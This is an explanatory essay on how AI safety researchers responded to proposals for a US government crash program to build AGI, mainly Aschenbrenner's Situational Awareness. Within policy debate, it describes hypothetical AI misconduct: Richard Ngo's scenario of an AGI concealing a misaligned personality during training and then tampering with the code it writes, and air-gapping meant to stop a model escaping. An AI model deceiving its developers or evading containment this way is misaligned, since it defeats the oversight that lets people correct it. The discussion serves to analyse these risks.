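# How AI Safety Thinkers Received Calls for a US Manhattan Project for AGI

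## What a Manhattan Project for AGI means, and who the safety thinkers are

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting and defending a US government project to build superintelligence before China. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. People who worry that advanced AI could end in catastrophe had already been using the phrase "Manhattan Project" for years, with different meanings.

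Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Definitions vary in how much they require. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), an early paper on crash programs for AGI, requires human-level ability in every cognitive domain. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission requires the same, but adds that AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to what most of the field means by superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every domain.

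AGI and superintelligence are hard to separate. Levin and Maas point out that a machine that could read at high-school level could also memorise all of Wikipedia, so AGI would be superhuman in many areas from its first day. It might also improve itself by doing AI research, a process the literature calls an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner suggests that hundreds of millions of AGIs might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. If he is right, a government project to build AGI is also a project to build superintelligence, whatever its stated goal.

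Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Making the system more capable does not solve it. Stuart Russell (2023), a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators that competence is the problem, just as a human chess player loses to a program because the program is more competent. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among malfunctions and treats malicious use separately (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The distinction matters for any government project because guards, secrecy and a lead over China affect who holds a powerful system but do not by themselves make the system obey its holder.

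### The wartime project and what people borrow from it

The original Manhattan Project grew out of a warning from scientists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium research might lead to "extremely powerful bombs". He believed that the German government was backing such research and urged Roosevelt to do the same. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, Roosevelt approved uranium research that October because he would not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such a weapon.

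The state took control of the project in 1942, when the Army Corps of Engineers began running it and the scientists moved into a supporting role. General Leslie Groves took command that September. By the end of the war, he and his staff had secretly spent about $2.2 billion. Many workers learned what they had been making only when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima. Secrecy also freed the project's managers from most of the politics of peacetime spending.

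Groves believed the war required scientists to go from laboratory to production in record time, even if that meant being less cautious than usual, and the Manhattan Project skipped the pilot-plant stage. Late in 1942 the supervising committee discovered that the physicist Arthur Compton was building the first experimental reactor under a stadium in Chicago without having told the committee or Groves. A runaway reaction in a crowded city was conceivable. Gosling recounts that Groves and a group of scientists needed several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small, and the experiment went ahead.

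The project also had priority access to scarce materials. Wartime factories filled orders by priority rating, and the project's rating rose from AA-3 in July 1942 to AA-1 in July 1944, according to the Manhattan District's official history (1947). From September 1942, the project could also assign the higher AAA rating to particular orders. Its overall rating started no higher than that of other war construction because a higher one would have attracted attention.

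The Manhattan Project's rival, Germany, made little progress toward an atomic weapon during the war, but the Allies feared a German bomb until an intelligence mission dispelled those fears in 1944.

Few people who apply the name to AI want all of this. Levin and Maas consider massive funding and strategic urgency the essential features. They see no need to gather the scientists at a remote site, since computing work can spread across the country, and they allow that a government might secretly support private companies instead of building its own laboratory. They base their sense of scale on past projects. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, or roughly $80 billion a year at 2020 GDP, while the Human Genome Project cost the equivalent of $400 million a year.

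In 2020 such a sum looked beyond the reach of any private company, but AI developers have since announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, as Bengio and colleagues note. Money alone therefore distinguishes a government project much less than it did, though a state can still add compulsion, secrecy and priority. The Commission adopted the Manhattan Project's idea of a race and its priority status, asking for a "DX" rating, a modern counterpart of the wartime ratings, but it did not ask for an Army takeover. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and he compared it to Apollo.

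### Three uses of the phrase

In its plainest sense, a Manhattan Project for AGI is a crash program to build AGI as fast as possible. Levin and Maas analysed such a program without recommending one, and explained why anyone would expect it to start suddenly. Extra money speeds up research only when the problem has enough "surface area", meaning it divides into well-defined parts that many teams can work on at once. The United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists knew. Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage for AI a "runway", when the theory is far enough along that engineering and money can finish the work within a few years.

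Before the runway appears, governments lose little by cooperating, since no amount of money would get them AGI soon. Once they believe it has appeared, each is tempted to build AGI first. Each may also start early as a precaution, reasoning that the other side can sprint too. This is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides compete although both would do better by holding back. A mistaken belief in the runway would have the same effect as a correct one. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought it most likely that more basic research had to come first, though they admitted that simply enlarging existing models might be enough. Aschenbrenner, who forecast AGI by 2027 from trends in computing power and algorithms, was in their terms claiming that the runway was already here.

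By 2023 the phrase was also being used to mean a crash program of safety research. Three writers called for one within two weeks that May. Leslie (2023) wrote *Better Call Geoff* in response to the resignation from Google of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who wanted to speak about the danger of machines taking control. An essay in Salon (2023) argued that nobody knew how to align an AI with social values, and proposed a "San Francisco Project" as urgent as the original but without the aim of building a weapon. Samuel Hammond's proposal was the most detailed. He made it in Politico and expanded on it a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023).

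Hammond gave his project five functions:

- It would bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and forestall an arms race.
- It would build government data centres with an "air gap", a deliberate disconnection from outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet.
- It would compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research and to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
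- It would let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models.
- It would train models for the government's own use.

He sorted research into tiers, similar to the safety levels for biology laboratories. Work that used or extended existing models could continue as before. A company building a model somewhat more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would have to disclose its plans and accept outside audits, and could not release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The largest training runs could take place only in government-owned data centres.

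The plan's purpose was safety, but it went well beyond safety research. Hammond wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could then afford, including some it had reason to think dangerous, to see years in advance what was coming. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the wartime project at $24 billion in today's money, so a project of that size could spend far more on training. He also chose the analogy to set himself apart from those who wanted a pause, because the Manhattan Project had tried to master atomic weapons, not to slow them down. Someone who feared the models themselves could fairly ask how this differed from a crash program with better security.

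Hammond's plan also includes the remaining meaning of the phrase, government control over private laboratories. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the most extreme form of control as a single project run directly by the government, which might amount to a ban on rival work if it took up all the necessary computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the name "US National Project" and allows for softer versions. Government control need not be used to speed up development. The same paper calls such a project very dangerous, but adds that if those running it found their strategy too risky, they might turn to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt.

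So a person could favour one of these things and oppose the others, and for a time readers could not tell from the phrase alone which one was meant. As late as October 2024, Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, wrote that many were asking whether the government needed a Manhattan Project for AI, either to advance the technology or to constrain it. A month later, the Commission made its meaning clear by describing its program as "dedicated to racing".

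### The safety thinkers and their disagreements before June 2024

The safety thinkers are a loose group of people who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and who see loss of control as one of the main dangers. Some work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies that build the most capable systems, or at smaller research bodies such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. Others work at policy organizations and draft rules for governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has studied the alignment problem for longer than most and is among the most pessimistic about it. Much of the field's money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

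Advocates of a pause overlap with several of these groups. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further, arguing for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence. The groups are not sharply separated, and Aschenbrenner himself had worked on alignment at OpenAI.

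Their oldest disagreement was over how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone would die. That same month, Anthropic said it was unsure and planned for cases ranging from fairly easy to practically impossible. Hammond tried to make his project acceptable on either view. If alignment was as hard as the pessimists believed, he wrote, then either everyone was dead anyway or the project would produce real evidence for shutting AI development down. His argument assumed that AGI would arrive whatever anyone did, short of a worldwide crackdown that he considered implausible. The pause advocates thought that governments and companies could still choose to stop, so they had reason to oppose building the dangerous model even to study it.

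Safety thinkers also disagreed about whether an American lead would make AI safer. The hopeful view is that a country well ahead of its rivals can be careful and can set the rules for everyone else. Hammond argued for building a safety regime at home first and extending it abroad later. His precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which traces back to a 1946 American report that came out of the Manhattan Project. The opposing worry is that a country racing to get ahead will sacrifice the caution its lead was supposed to allow. Levin and Maas took both arguments seriously. They wrote that sudden national sprints could compromise safety, but that if democracies ignored the signs, an authoritarian state might sprint in secret and achieve global dominance.

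The wartime record supports the sceptics here, though it is only one case. A country can use a lead to be more careful only if it knows it has one. Groves was far ahead of Germany but did not know it, and he kept taking shortcuts to save time.

The last disagreement was about whether to tell governments that AGI was near. Levin and Maas had considered whether their proposed public measures of how close the runway was might be an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm by spreading. They decided that open discussion was better than "state actors groping privately for answers". But by their own analysis, the race starts when a government believes AGI is within reach. Public measures could calm a government that had overestimated its rival, but could just as easily alarm one that had not been paying attention.

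By 2023, silence was hardly an option. Russell was testifying in the Senate, and Hammond was telling readers of Politico that in two years forecasters had moved their expected date for a weak form of AGI from around 2040 to 2026. That July, policy researchers writing in Lawfare had joined colleagues from universities, think tanks and industry in defining "frontier" models as those capable enough to severely threaten public safety and global security. They were arguing for regulation, but an official who heard that a technology could threaten global security might equally conclude that his own country should have it first. Szilard and Einstein, by contrast, got what they asked for, an American research effort to match the German one they feared. Even so, according to an article in War on the Rocks, Einstein late in life called signing the letter his biggest regret.

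## June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at nineteen. At OpenAI he worked on the superalignment team, which researched how to make AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts for feedback on a safety research document, which the company regarded as leaking sensitive information. Aalborg University, which assigns his essay in a course, tells students he was fired after raising security concerns. The two accounts are compatible, and the labs' poor security became one of his main complaints in the essay.

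Aschenbrenner released the 165-page *Situational Awareness* on June 4 and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it. The fund, which Aalborg puts at more than $1.5 billion, gave him a financial interest in the boom he was forecasting. He wrote that he had drawn only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

Aschenbrenner shared the safety thinkers' fear of losing control of AI but rejected their usual remedies. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter, he credited the "doomers" with foreseeing AGI, but called their proposals naive and accused them of ignoring authoritarian governments. He was equally critical of the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He called his own position "AGI realism", which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and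 that "we need to not screw it up". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked on safety at OpenAI, observed that Aschenbrenner worried about a superintelligence acting on its own, but much more about one that obeyed an authoritarian regime.

### From AGI in 2027 to a race with China

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from a forecast that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", though he treats it as the expected case in the rest of the essay. He compared GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a bright high-school student. He attributed the improvement to more computing power, better algorithms and "unhobbling", or removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by giving a chatbot tools. Aschenbrenner expected "effective compute", which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow about 100,000-fold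 in the four years to the end of 2027. He thought a second jump of the same size could then produce models able to do an AI researcher's job. The trends he cited, half an order of magnitude a year each for hardware and algorithms, give only 10,000-fold growth over four years, so his figure assumes that growth would speed up.

The next step is automated AI research. *From AGI to Superintelligence* points out that AI researchers read papers, think of experiments, write code and interpret the results, all of which a machine could do without a body. Aschenbrenner expected there to be enough chips by 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. They would all have to share the same computers for their experiments, which he considered the most important bottleneck, so he assumed that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only about ten times faster. His friend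 James Bradbury asked why the tens of thousands of researchers in academia contribute so little to progress at the leading labs if extra researchers help so much. Aschenbrenner thought this was perhaps the most compelling form of the objection, but he still expected superintelligence by the end of the decade.

He then argued, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, that whoever had superintelligence could do decades of weapons research in a few years and gain a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat or disarm any rival. He cited the Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years more advanced won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, or perhaps a lead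 of months in a fast intelligence explosion. Such a lead might even overcome nuclear deterrence, he argued, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a gap of decades in military technology can decide a conventional war, but it is no evidence that AI would open such a gap in a year or two. Aschenbrenner's argument for that claim depended on the intelligence explosion happening roughly as he described and on its results quickly reaching weapons, factories and armies.

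Aschenbrenner thought China could compete with the United States for a decisive advantage. He conceded that the best Chinese models of mid-2024 were at most comparable to those of second-tier American labs, but he thought China could catch up by building more computing capacity and stealing American algorithms. He estimated that Chinese-made AI chips were only two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, a handicap the Chinese government could afford. He expected the largest computing clusters to need about 100 gigawatts of power, and over the previous decade China had added generating capacity roughly equal to the total US capacity.

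In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner distinguished the theft of model weights from the theft of algorithmic secrets. A spy who copied a model's weights, which are a large file, would have the finished system, while one who learned a lab's algorithmic secrets would know how to build such a system. He considered protecting the secrets more urgent because the labs were already inventing the methods that would lead to AGI, and thousands of employees knew them. He thought keeping them secret could give the United States an advantage equivalent to having ten to a hundred times more computing power. He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

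Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. China could then begin its own explosion from the same starting point, even if it had been far behind until then. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 meant some chance of preventing theft by the most capable states.

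### Why he thought companies could not manage it

Aschenbrenner called the government effort he expected "The Project". In the chapter of that name, he gave five reasons for not leaving superintelligence to startups. He did so reluctantly, describing himself as a believer in the private sector who would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry.

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so anyone building it, even a private company, would be doing defense work. He thought the early priority would be protection against new threats such as superhuman hacking, engineered diseases and drones that could destroy the nuclear deterrent.

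He also wanted a "sane chain of command", because a chief executive with a private superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need the cooperation of employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner preferred to trust the constitution, the courts and the officers who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained the American military for a very long time. The labs' special governance structures, he wrote, had collapsed at their first test. But his own warning about dictatorship, that a ruler with perfectly obedient robot soldiers would no longer have to fear a coup, weakens this argument. By the same reasoning, officers could no longer restrain an American president by refusing orders if robots had replaced the soldiers.

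Aschenbrenner cited someone he described only as a high-level expert, who estimated that China could probably steal AGI weights if it made this its top priority, even after a crash security effort by the companies. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the probability to single digits. Such a project would put researchers in secure facilities, vet and monitor them constantly, and limit their freedom to leave. It would also disconnect data centres from outside networks and guard them like military bases. Aschenbrenner thought security alone was enough to require government involvement. A single anonymous estimate is weak support for such a sweeping conclusion, though Google DeepMind's low rating of its own security makes the general worry credible.

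On safety, Aschenbrenner argued that commercial competition could push every lab to race through the intelligence explosion, and that regulation would be too slow to stop them. He compared the period to fighting a war, with leaders making life-or-death decisions from ambiguous data. In his example, alignment tests give worrying results, and leaders must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. They then receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He admitted that he was not confident a government would handle this well, but he was more confident that startups would not.

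Aschenbrenner's remaining argument was about international stability. The United States would have to win the race, protect its data centres from sabotage or attack, and stop countries such as North Korea and Iran from using superintelligence to build new weapons. It would also need ways to shut down rogue superintelligences from other people's careless projects. He did not think a company could enforce any of this abroad.

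### How a lead could buy safety

Aschenbrenner argued that a lead over China would make AI safer, which is the important claim for readers worried about loss of control. He thought it might be necessary to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to be more sure the systems were safe, or to move a large share of computing power from making them more capable to aligning them. A country can do either only if it is far enough ahead to slow down. He described this as being able to "cash in" parts of the lead.

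Aschenbrenner put a healthy lead at "say 2 years" and said that a lead of two months would leave no margin for safety. In the chapter on security he made the same contrast between one to two years and one to two months. He did not derive these figures, but the difference matters. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, while a country only two months ahead would finish the pause four months behind if its rival kept going at the same pace.

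Aschenbrenner cared so much about security because he thought the American lead over China would provide time for safety work, and that lead would disappear if China stole the model weights. He used the same reasoning to present a faster American effort as a safety measure, since each month gained on China could later be spent on alignment.

But someone would have to decide to give up part of the lead. Aschenbrenner argued that being even months behind could mean permanent subjection, which gives leaders a strong reason never to give up a month. His three-month dilemma shows that he saw this problem. His answer was a lead long enough that part of it could be spared, and a government serious enough to make that choice.

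The plan also works only if an extra six months is enough to solve alignment. Aschenbrenner was optimistic. He saw easy gains throughout the field and gave the existing approach a "pretty reasonable shot" at mostly working for systems somewhat smarter than humans. But vastly smarter systems frightened him, and he wrote that "we're counting way too much on luck here". Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would expect much less from a six-month delay, so the value of an American lead depends on how hard alignment is, which people already disagreed about.

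Aschenbrenner called the alternative of a safety treaty with China "fanciful". He argued that by the time both governments took AGI seriously enough to fear it, they would also understand what the winner stood to gain. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and race to superintelligence, and would suspect the other of doing so. He contrasted this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A country that cheated then could build more bombs but could not escape retaliation, whereas a country that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a few months' lead and win outright.

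He therefore proposed that the United States seek an agreement only once it was clear that it would win the race. It would then offer China and other adversaries a guarantee of non-interference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for accepting limits on superintelligence and rules for its safe use. He expected them to accept because they would know they had lost. The offer was partly meant to keep them from a last-ditch attack on Western data centres. But in a note to the same chapter he recognised that rivals would have a strong incentive to disable those data centres before the leader pulled irreversibly ahead, so by his own account they would have the most reason to strike while the United States was still securing its lead.

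### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner thought the Defense Department might work with the AI labs as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that the labs, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts. Despite the project's name, he did not expect the Army to take over the labs, though he did not rule it out. The labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge, he wrote, much as they had "voluntarily" made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

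Aschenbrenner's plan also gave Congress a supervisory role. He noted that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, and suggested that this time the Senate should confirm the key officials. His plan left more to business than the government does with nuclear weapons. American companies make components for warheads, but the government never lets them possess a complete one. Once the dangerous period had passed, he expected companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence, much as Boeing had turned its work on military bombers into the 707 airliner.

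Aschenbrenner proposed two circles of allies. He modeled the inner one on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Democracies with something to contribute would build superintelligence together: Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO countries for their industry. He hoped these allies would also act as a check on how the United States used it.

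The outer circle followed Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, and the later non-proliferation system. Dictatorships could join. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with members and promise not to use it offensively against them. In exchange, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on uses with military potential. Britain would help decide how to use the technology, while countries in the outer circle would have to rely on the coalition's promise.

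### Prediction or advocacy

Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive". He said he was predicting a government project, whether or not anyone liked it. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, The Project to begin by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) later scored his predictions against evidence available by May 2026.

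Aschenbrenner expected the government to act because it had done so before, though late and clumsily. In early March 2020 hardly anyone in authority took Covid seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and a full effort to build the bomb began only in December 1941. In AI, he thought the change might come when a system helped a novice make a biological weapon, or when officials discovered that China had infiltrated the labs. The government did eventually mobilise in both of his precedents, so they are little evidence of how often it fails to.

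Aschenbrenner also repeatedly advocated for The Project in the chapter. He titled one part "Why The Project is the only way" and ended it by calling The Project "the only sane one" of the available options. Elsewhere he wrote that the United States "must win" and that the labs have a duty to work with the military.

He offered a way to reconcile the two. He wrote that the Project was inevitable but would not inevitably be good, and that people could still influence when it started, which allies joined and how competently it ran. On that reading, his advice to start a couple of years early is about how to handle something that will happen anyway. But that reading does not explain the five grounds. To predict a government project, he needed to show only that officials would come to want one, but he spent most of the chapter arguing that they would be right to want it.

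By claiming that The Project is inevitable, Aschenbrenner also avoids having to show that it is better than regulation or a treaty, each of which he dismissed in a few sentences. If it is certain to happen, people who dislike it can only argue about its design. His prediction could also be self-fulfilling, since officials who read that a race is coming may start to prepare for one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, called his account "performative" for this reason. Aschenbrenner compared people who saw AGI coming to Szilard, who foresaw the bomb and helped start American work on it.

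### Who read it

The essay soon found readers well beyond San Francisco. On June 23, Axios published ten takeaways from it for a general audience, including the claim that superintelligence would be America's most important defense project. In August, Trent Kannegieter examined its assumptions in Lawfare, whose readers follow national security law. By November, a lecturer at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, an engineering college in Indiana, had prepared slides on it.

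Ivanka Trump, whose father won the presidency that November, endorsed the essay on X. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on protecting such a project from Chinese espionage and sabotage, linked to her post along with the essay and the Commission's report to Congress. The Free Press later opened an article about control of the most dangerous AI systems with Aschenbrenner's warning.

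This is evidence that people close to power paid attention, but not that any official adopted his plan. Aaronson found it very hard to imagine anyone in the national security establishment reading the essay without being terrified. Aschenbrenner had written that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs. His essay let anyone in Washington read what he thought those people knew, along with his argument that the government should take charge.

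## Summer 2024: first replies from safety researchers

Much of *Situational Awareness* was already familiar to safety researchers. Aschenbrenner dedicated it to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and thanked several people in the field for formative discussions. They included Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with Sutskever, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. Many replies appeared on X and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people worried about AI risk debate.

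In *The Leopold Model*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) collected dozens of these reactions, restated the essay claim by claim and gave rough odds on each. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had already covered Aschenbrenner's podcast interview in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He sent Aschenbrenner a draft, and after some discussion he decided that their views were closer than he had realised.

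### Agreement on timing and security

Rob Bensinger of MIRI rejected the essay's main recommendation, but his *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) began with the points he thought it got right. He agreed that superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years away, not 50 or more, and that mishandling it could kill everyone. He also agreed that the companies building it were not serious about the danger and should make protecting their secrets a top priority. He thought the arguments for short timelines had a lot of holes, but he valued the essay's candid public account of the situation.

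Some people who studied AI trends closely ended up near Aschenbrenner's dates. Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI had expected to be much more doubtful than Aschenbrenner that "drop-in remote workers", AI systems able to take over a remote employee's job, would arrive by 2027, but when they compared notes, they were not far apart. David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, a programme director at a British research funder, used Epoch's estimates that computing power was growing 4.1-fold a year and algorithms were improving threefold. Those rates multiply to about twelvefold a year, so the 100,000-fold increase that Aschenbrenner expected in four years would take a little over four and a half. Davidad's calculation put AGI in the second quarter of 2028, which he joked was much more reasonable than late 2027. His own median was 2031.

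Respondents agreed even more about security. Mowshowitz was 95% confident that a state could easily break into the leading labs, and he wanted this fixed whether or not AGI was close. By his account, OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner that it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, found both that and the call for an arms race outrageous. She wanted a strong safety culture at the labs and hard diplomatic work to avoid a second Cold War.

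Piper's position is consistent because good security is as useful in a pause as in a race. Anyone who steals a model can keep developing it after everyone else has stopped. But Aschenbrenner also used security to argue for government control, and fewer people accepted that argument. Mowshowitz thought the government would probably have to help the labs and should certainly pressure them, but he was not sure the labs would fail if they really tried.

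### Whether the winner could control what it built

Bensinger's main objection was that a country gains nothing by winning a race to build something it cannot control. He compared superintelligence to a doomsday device, arguing that anyone who starts building one will eventually make a fatal error that kills everyone, including themselves. An American lead would then determine only which country made the error. In *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a new MIRI employee called Bensinger's reply typical of views at MIRI.

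Aschenbrenner and MIRI had disagreed before the essay was published. In April 2024, after OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky described him as a political opponent of MIRI, both within effective altruism and in his earlier job at the FTX Foundation, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Yudkowsky added that he had no reason to think Aschenbrenner had done anything shady.

Aschenbrenner and Mowshowitz agreed that everyone would lose if developers pushed ahead without properly solving alignment. In his essay, Aschenbrenner called muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", though perhaps the only one available. But he believed that a limited period of intense work could solve the problem, and that automated researchers only somewhat smarter than people could do much of that work.

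A LessWrong commenter thought these automated researchers were the plan's best feature because they would make up for slow human alignment research. Bensinger doubted that an AI could be capable enough to help much and still limited enough to trust. Someone would have to check whether it was honest and its solutions were correct. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, they might have only weeks or months to learn how to do this with a system nobody had seen before. Aschenbrenner's plan relied partly on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Mowshowitz did not believe this was true in the cases that mattered most.

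Bensinger also doubted that a government could carry out the plan. He compared it to asking a large bureaucracy to open a thirty-digit combination lock, because officials would have to get a long series of technical decisions exactly right in a field that had so far progressed slowly. When a reader asked for evidence of this slow progress, another suggested a forecasting contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. In 2021, contestants had predicted AI performance on four benchmarks. By the following year, AI had beaten the predictions on three of them, scoring 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems where the forecast was 12.7%. It fell short only on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberately misleading pictures, scoring 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%, which is weak evidence about how fast anyone could align a superintelligence.

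Mowshowitz thought he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mainly about how difficult alignment is, and Aschenbrenner agreed that being more pessimistic about it would greatly change his conclusions. Mowshowitz guessed that developers had about a 10% chance of solving alignment with little time to spare, and about a 40% chance with several extra years and very large resources. He warned that these numbers were tentative. If they are roughly right, a big lead would make success about four times as likely, but failure would still be more likely than not. The 40% also assumes more time than Aschenbrenner's "healthy" two-year lead would allow.

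Mowshowitz saw another difficulty, which Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of the lead does not address. Leaders would have to recognise that the next system was the dangerous one before they built it. If they stopped too early, they could waste the time they had saved, and he thought they could probably pause only once.

Richard Ngo, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, described how the automated researchers might fail. In his scenario, an AGI develops a second, misaligned personality during training, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot had shown an erratic personality called Sydney in 2023. The AGI is clever enough to hide it until training ends. The lab then has the AGI write code, which gives it access to the lab's servers. Cutting those servers off from the internet, as Aschenbrenner proposed, would make it harder for the AGI to copy itself elsewhere, but would not stop it from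 tampering with the code it was writing. In his 2026 review of the essay, Dubach concluded that research on deceptive AI behaviour had weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

Scott Aaronson knew Aschenbrenner from the superalignment team and called the essay one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. A reader of his blog who signed as jonathan objected that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence, so starting a race with China was just about the worst thing to do. Aaronson conceded that Aschenbrenner had only "pretty weak rebuttals" to this, such as the claim that alignment had gone better than expected so far. He still took the scenario seriously because, in his own view, AI that helps bad people destroy the world might become realistic decades before AI that decides to destroy it by itself.

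Jonathan replied that any AI powerful enough to give China a decisive advantage would also be beyond China's control. Aaronson's argument works only if there is a period when AI is powerful enough to conquer the world but its owners can still control it. If that period lasts decades, who owns the AI matters a great deal, but if it lasts months or never comes, Bensinger's objection applies.

### The Project or a ban

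Some readers took the essay as a simple call to race. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, praised much of its analysis but thought racing China to AGI was one of the worst things anyone could try to do. Aschenbrenner told Mowshowitz that he was not saying the race was all that mattered. He thought a close race would almost certainly end badly, and he wanted The Project because he saw no other way to avoid one. Mowshowitz accepted this, and did not think it was obvious that The Project would speed up AI more than leaving it to private companies. But he still opposed pushing toward superintelligence any faster.

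Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to ban AI smarter than humans until scientists understood the problem far better. Some governments might not yet be convinced, so he suggested starting by confining advanced AI development to a few computing centres under uniform monitoring, with no government exempt. Companies could still rent chips there, and governments could stop development if they later agreed to.

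Bensinger thought a ban was much easier to achieve than The Project, because governments routinely ban things far less dangerous than AGI. He also thought the essay required strange behavior from officials, who would have to understand superintelligence well enough to see its dangers and then choose to build it anyway. David Manheim, another safety researcher, made nearly the same point. Their argument is strongest if officials share their view of the odds of disaster. An official who put those odds at 5% might well accept the risk to keep China from building superintelligence first.

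On LessWrong, one commenter argued that the US would have reason to race even if doom were 95% likely, since in the other 5% of cases the first country to finish would probably dominate the world. Another replied that a government could try to stop China from building a doomsday weapon without building its own. The first commenter answered that, short of nuclear war, the US could do little to deter China except negotiate. A commenter named Akash favoured negotiation but thought its supporters needed a concrete plan for a joint project, including who would run it, who would pay and what would happen when the US and China disagreed. He expected that many national security officials would agree that cooperation was safer in principle but would not trust it to work in practice.

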